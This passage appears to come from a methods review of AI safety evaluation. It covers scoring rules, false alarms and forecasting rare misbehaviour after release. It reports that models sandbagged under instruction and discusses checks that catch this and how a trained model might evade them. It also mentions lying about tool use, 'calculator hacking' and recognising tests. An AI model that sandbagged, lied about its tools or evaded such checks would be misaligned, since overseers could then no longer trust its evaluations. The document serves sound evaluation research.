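The single-failure rule is much better than averaging at finding a model with one serious defect. Averaging is much better at finding a model with many small defects, but only if the tests are independent, and most of that advantage disappears at a correlation of 0.5. These figures support separate thresholds, since the dangers that worry developers most are usually specific, such as help with one type of weapon.

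A single test catches the most, 80%, if the company knows in advance which area is dangerous. The single-failure rule catches fewer because its cutoffs have to be stricter. A single test would catch only 20% of models that are slightly worse in every area.

#### The cost in false alarms

The comparison above holds false alarms at 5% in total. The total can rise well above that if staff give each test its own 5% limit instead, as is tempting in practice. Eight independent tests would then wrongly stop 34% of safe models, by the same arithmetic as for medical tests where any positive counts. With a correlation of 0.5 between tests, the figure is still about 22%. If 2 models in 100 were dangerous and the tests were independent, staff would have to investigate about 33 safe models to find the two dangerous ones.

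Small samples can cause many of these failures. Pal used 80 prompts for each of five kinds of harm. If a model's true failure rate is 15% for every kind and the limit is 20%, its measured rate would exceed the limit by chance on any given kind about 8% of the time, and on at least one of the five about 35% of the time. Its measured rate across all 400 prompts would exceed 20% well under 1% of the time. A team that wants separate limits needs enough prompts for each one.

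Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a rule that flags a model when either of two checks fails. They told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some questions. The first check detects improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. It caught at least 90% of the models that were cautious only on some questions, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout. The second check, which compares a model's level with its past level, caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout. The combined rule caught 94% to 97% of every kind.

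An "either" rule clearly does better here because the checks detect different behavior. But the first check alone has a false-positive rate of 10%, so the combined rate must be at least that high. The deceptive behavior also came from the researchers' instructions, and a model trained to evade both checks might be harder to catch.

Retesting removes many false alarms. If a model that fails a test is retested with new questions, and the failure counts only if it fails both times, the false-alarm rate for eight independent tests drops from 34% to about 2%. A test that catches 80% of the models with a certain defect would then catch 64%, assuming the two rounds are independent. Retesting can't correct an error that recurs, such as a judge that always misreads a particular model's style.

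When the possible harm is severe, missing a dangerous model may be much worse than delaying a safe one. In that case, it makes sense to respond to a first failure with closer testing and temporary extra safeguards rather than a final verdict. Averages are still useful alongside the limits, for example to track whether refusals have improved across many model versions.

### Checking a published safety score

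These questions can be asked of any published safety composite:

1. What outcome should the score predict, and has anyone tested it on that outcome with models that played no part in building it?
2. What would a model score if it refused every request, or called everything unsafe?
3. Do any two parts correlate so strongly that the composite counts one behavior twice?
4. Do the parts share a judge or an answer format, and has a person checked the judge's errors separately for each model?
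5. Does the score predict the outcome better than a general capability score, and better than one safety test named in advance?
6. How many separate developers do the models come from, and does the result survive leaving out any one of them?
7. Can a good result offset a dangerous one? If so, are the separate results published?
8. If one failure decides, how often would a safe model fail at least one test?

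## Predicting rare misbehavior after release

The most direct external check on a safety composite is how often a model misbehaves after release. This outcome is rare, since few conversations go wrong and few models cause a serious incident.

### Rare among conversations and rare among models

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior during two weeks of ordinary ChatGPT use of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The rates ranged from 2 to 322 cases per 100,000 responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 responses would occur 25,000 times a day, so a developer with access to the logs could count many cases of even the rarest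 kinds.

Extra traffic doesn't help predict which models will cause a serious incident, because each model counts only once. Suppose 3 of 40 released models had such an incident. A test with an observed AUC of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1, so it could be worse than guessing or close to perfect. Three incidents would also be too few to compare a composite with its best component, since detecting a 0.05 difference in AUC takes 40 to 200 incidents. Useless tests could also look predictive by chance. If only one of the 40 models had an incident and researchers tried 30 useless, unrelated tests, there would be a 53% chance that at least one test ranked that model as the riskiest.

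The rate of each kind of misbehavior is a more practical outcome, because it gives every model 20 measurements instead of one yes or no. But using it assumes that ordinary misbehavior is related to serious harm. A model that often invents search results may be no more likely than others to help with an attack.

### What a clean result rules out

Before release, a tester usually has far fewer conversations than the logs will later hold, and often sees no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean result leaves plausible:

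p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Prompts, all clean | Upper 95% bound per 100,000 | Events a day at that rate, in 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 7.5 million |
| 10,000 | 30 | 750,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 75,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 7,500 |

Seeing no misbehavior in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of 300 per 100,000. In GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 misbehaviors had lower rates.

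The bound assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real use and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 600 per 100,000. Clean results on one behavior also don't lower the bound for another. A model with no failures on ten behaviors, each tested with 1,000 prompts, gets a perfect average, but the bound for each behavior is still 300 per 100,000.

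If neither of two models fails during testing, the results can't show which is safer. Even when failures do appear, a tester needs about 80 from the better model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the other fails 1.5 times as often. If the better model fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, that requires about 800,000 conversations with each model.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to forecast these rates by replaying real conversations:

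1. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. The unreleased model wrote the next response.
3. An AI grader with fixed instructions labeled each response for misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. The share of responses with a given label became the forecast for that category.
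5. After release, the same grader labeled real conversations with the new model.

The data consist of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They leave out business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

One alternative to the simulation was a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these in its launch decisions, but they cover only nine categories, all for disallowed content. Among those nine, when a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of changes this large in 84% of cases.

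The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). In five cases only the simulation was right, and there were no cases where only the prompts were right. The exact test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.06, and the 13 cases are not independent because they come from only three changes of model.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were in the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the test showed no change from one release to the next, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as an error. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts were right seven times. The ties still count as failures, because a test cannot predict a change if no model ever gives an unsafe answer on it.

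#### The previous rate as a rival

The simplest forecast, the previous-rate baseline, is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It requires no new test. The simulation came closer than this baseline to GPT-5.4's real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation is better).

The simulation predicted better than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need a warning about the large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and using the previous rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed.

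Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of that agreement comes from lasting differences between categories. For example, fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates had a correlation of 0.88 with the simulation's predictions and 0.87 with the previous rates.

A better measure of what the simulation adds is how well it predicts changes from the previous rate. For GPT-5.4, the predicted and real changes correlate at only about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, or about 0.7 without one category, "calculator hacking". Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because any error in the previous rate shifts the predicted and real changes in the same direction.

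Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it were doing a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous rate of 11.0 was also too low, but much closer. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how tools responded. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer can fix much of this mismatch with better engineering, but errors as large as 21-fold make the current forecasts risky to rely on.

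OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold and states that, at the scale tested, the method can't measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior just below that limit could occur more than 12,000 times a day.

#### What it implies for a single direct measure

The study compares ways of measuring each misbehavior but does not compare a composite with its parts, so it can't show whether averaging safety tests helps.

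The results from Williams and colleagues support measuring the behavior itself in the setting where it will occur, rather than testing it on unusually hard prompts. For example, GPT-5.4 never gave unsafe help with non-violent crimes on the challenging prompts. Williams and colleagues converted that result into a predicted rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's prediction of 12.0. The conversion may have made the challenging prompts look less predictive than they are, because the researchers fitted a line with two unknowns to only three earlier releases.

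Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

The published rates also make it possible to build a small composite, the plain average of the simulation's forecast and the previous rate. Williams and colleagues scored forecasts by how improbable they made the observed counts. For rare events, predicting a rate p when the observed rate is θ costs about

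p − θ + θ ln(θ/p)

more than a perfect forecast. With rates per 100,000, the forecast for calculator hacking costs 1.7 − 35.2 + 35.2 ln(35.2/1.7), or 73 points. The next table adds up these penalties for GPT-5.4. The typical error is the factor by which a forecast was too high or too low, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Penalty, all 20 categories | Penalty without "lying about tools" | Typical error |
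|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 235 | 234 | 1.75-fold |
| Previous rate | 171 | 73 | 1.80-fold |
| Average of the two | 123 | 105 | 1.70-fold |

The average has the lowest total penalty, although it was the most accurate of the three in only one category, because it is never the least accurate and so reduces each part's largest errors. The previous rate was far too low for lying about tools (65 predicted, 207 observed), and the simulation was far too low for fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

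This is weak evidence for the composite. Without one category, lying about tools, the previous rate alone would have performed best, and the typical errors are nearly the same for all three predictors. Also, nobody committed to the averaging rule before the outcomes were known.

The penalty also gives little weight to the rarest behaviors. The simulation predicted 1.3 cases of extremism per 100,000 when the real rate was 4.6, which added 2.5 points to the penalty. A smaller relative error on fabricated facts added 105. If extremist content does more harm per case than a made-up fact, a forecast can score well and still be far off on the more harmful behavior.

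### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

A behavior that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Several recent methods try to estimate such rates without first observing the behavior.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behavior, then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. In their model, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the behavior once in a million tries and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000, the base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so the constant is two-thirds. The model then predicts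 a probability of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to be useful as a warning, but too coarse for choosing between two similar models. The forecasts depend on the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so a few unusual prompts can shift them. Most of the experiments also used the probability of one specific harmful text as a stand-in for the probability of harmful answers in general.

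#### Sampling from a steered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives such answers often. They sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

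Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time and is 5,000 times more likely than the original model to give each of those harmful answers. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, 250 would be harmful, and each would count as 1/5,000 of an event. The total would be 0.05 events, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. Drawing 500 samples from the original model instead would produce no harmful answers 95% of the time, which would show only that its rate is probably below 1 in 170.

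In practice the weights vary, and an estimate can depend heavily on a few answers with large weights. If the unsafe version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

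Their results also show that testing only one answer per prompt can be misleading. When the researchers took only the most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Two models that tie on a standard safety test can therefore differ when people ask the same question many times.

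Rewording matters even more. One model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia rose from about 1 in a million to 19% after a harmless-looking rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will cause harm in use, where people phrase questions in many ways. Angell and colleagues reply that estimates from many prompts can predict the worst risk among new ones. But they tested this by randomly splitting 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so almost every question had versions on both sides of the split, which made the test easier than one on new questions.

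#### Other methods and their checks

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) retrain the model's weights to make the event more common, then apply the same kind of correction. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish separately. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used for retraining. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events that rare were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average.

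These are the best-checked results for very rare events, but the models were small (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters), and events whose probability can be verified are simpler than real harm. Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which searches by making small changes to existing texts. They report that it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

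Liu and colleagues avoid creating an unsafe model. They have the original model write many answers at once and pause it at intervals. At each pause, they copy unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event, drop some of the others, and adjust the answers' weights so that the estimate stays unbiased.

All these methods improve a single component by making a low rate measurable. They could help a safety composite whose components would otherwise all score zero. But most require access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom have for commercial models, and all of them still require knowing which prompts people will send.

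### The missing study

In a forum post also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the OpenAI team argues that safety evaluations should be forecasts that are scored after release. A study of this kind could test composites directly by comparing four forecasts of the rate of each misbehavior in the weeks after a release.

| Forecast | How it predicts each category's rate |
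|---|---|
| Previous rate | The current model's rate, measured over its most recent weeks |
| Best single evaluation | One evaluation, named in advance and converted into a rate |
| Composite | The plain average of the previous rate and the converted results of all the evaluations |
| Overall safety score | The previous rate, raised or lowered by the same percentage in every category |

The last row is there because published safety composites usually give one number per model. A single number can only predict that all categories of misbehavior will move in the same direction. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate rose in 13 categories and fell in 7, so a single number could have predicted the direction correctly in at most 13 of the 20.

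The researchers should deposit the forecasts, the grader's instructions, the analysis code and the previous rates with a third party before the release. OpenAI's experience shows why all four matter. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later found that they had copied one previous rate wrongly, as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it changed the p-value for the comparison with the previous rate from 0.20 to 0.66.

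A high forecast may also lead a developer to fix the model before release. The forecast will then look wrong because the fix prevented the misbehavior, just as a doctor's rating of high risk can look wrong when good care prevents the harm. The study should therefore repeat all the forecasts on the final version of the model.

People need to check the labels, because an AI grader's mistakes would affect both the forecasts and the outcome. A grader that sees only the conversation could also miss much of the harm that depends on the user's circumstances. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge rated the same financial and health advice with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when the judge knew their circumstances.

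Scoring predictions by the size of their error on a logarithmic scale seems better than using OpenAI's penalty, because it gives rare and common behaviors equal importance. If some harms are much worse than others, the researchers can set weights for them in advance.

The main obstacle is the number of releases needed. In the GPT-5.4 data, the average of the two forecasts had a typical error of 1.70-fold, compared with 1.80-fold for the previous rate. Detecting a difference that small with 80% power would take about 170 independent forecasts, or eight or nine releases with 20 categories each. But the forecasts are not independent, because one change in training or in the system prompt can affect many categories at once. If the results within a release correlate at only 0.1, the study needs about 25 releases, so several developers would have to take part.

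Outside researchers could supply some of the forecasts, but only the developers can supply the real rates. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data, but 64% of the time the simulation still correctly predicted which of two models would do better.

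Serious incidents would be too few to use as the outcome, but the participating developers could record them under one shared definition, along with the forecasts made before each release. After enough releases, they could use those records to check whether the models with high rates of ordinary misbehavior were also the ones that caused serious harm.
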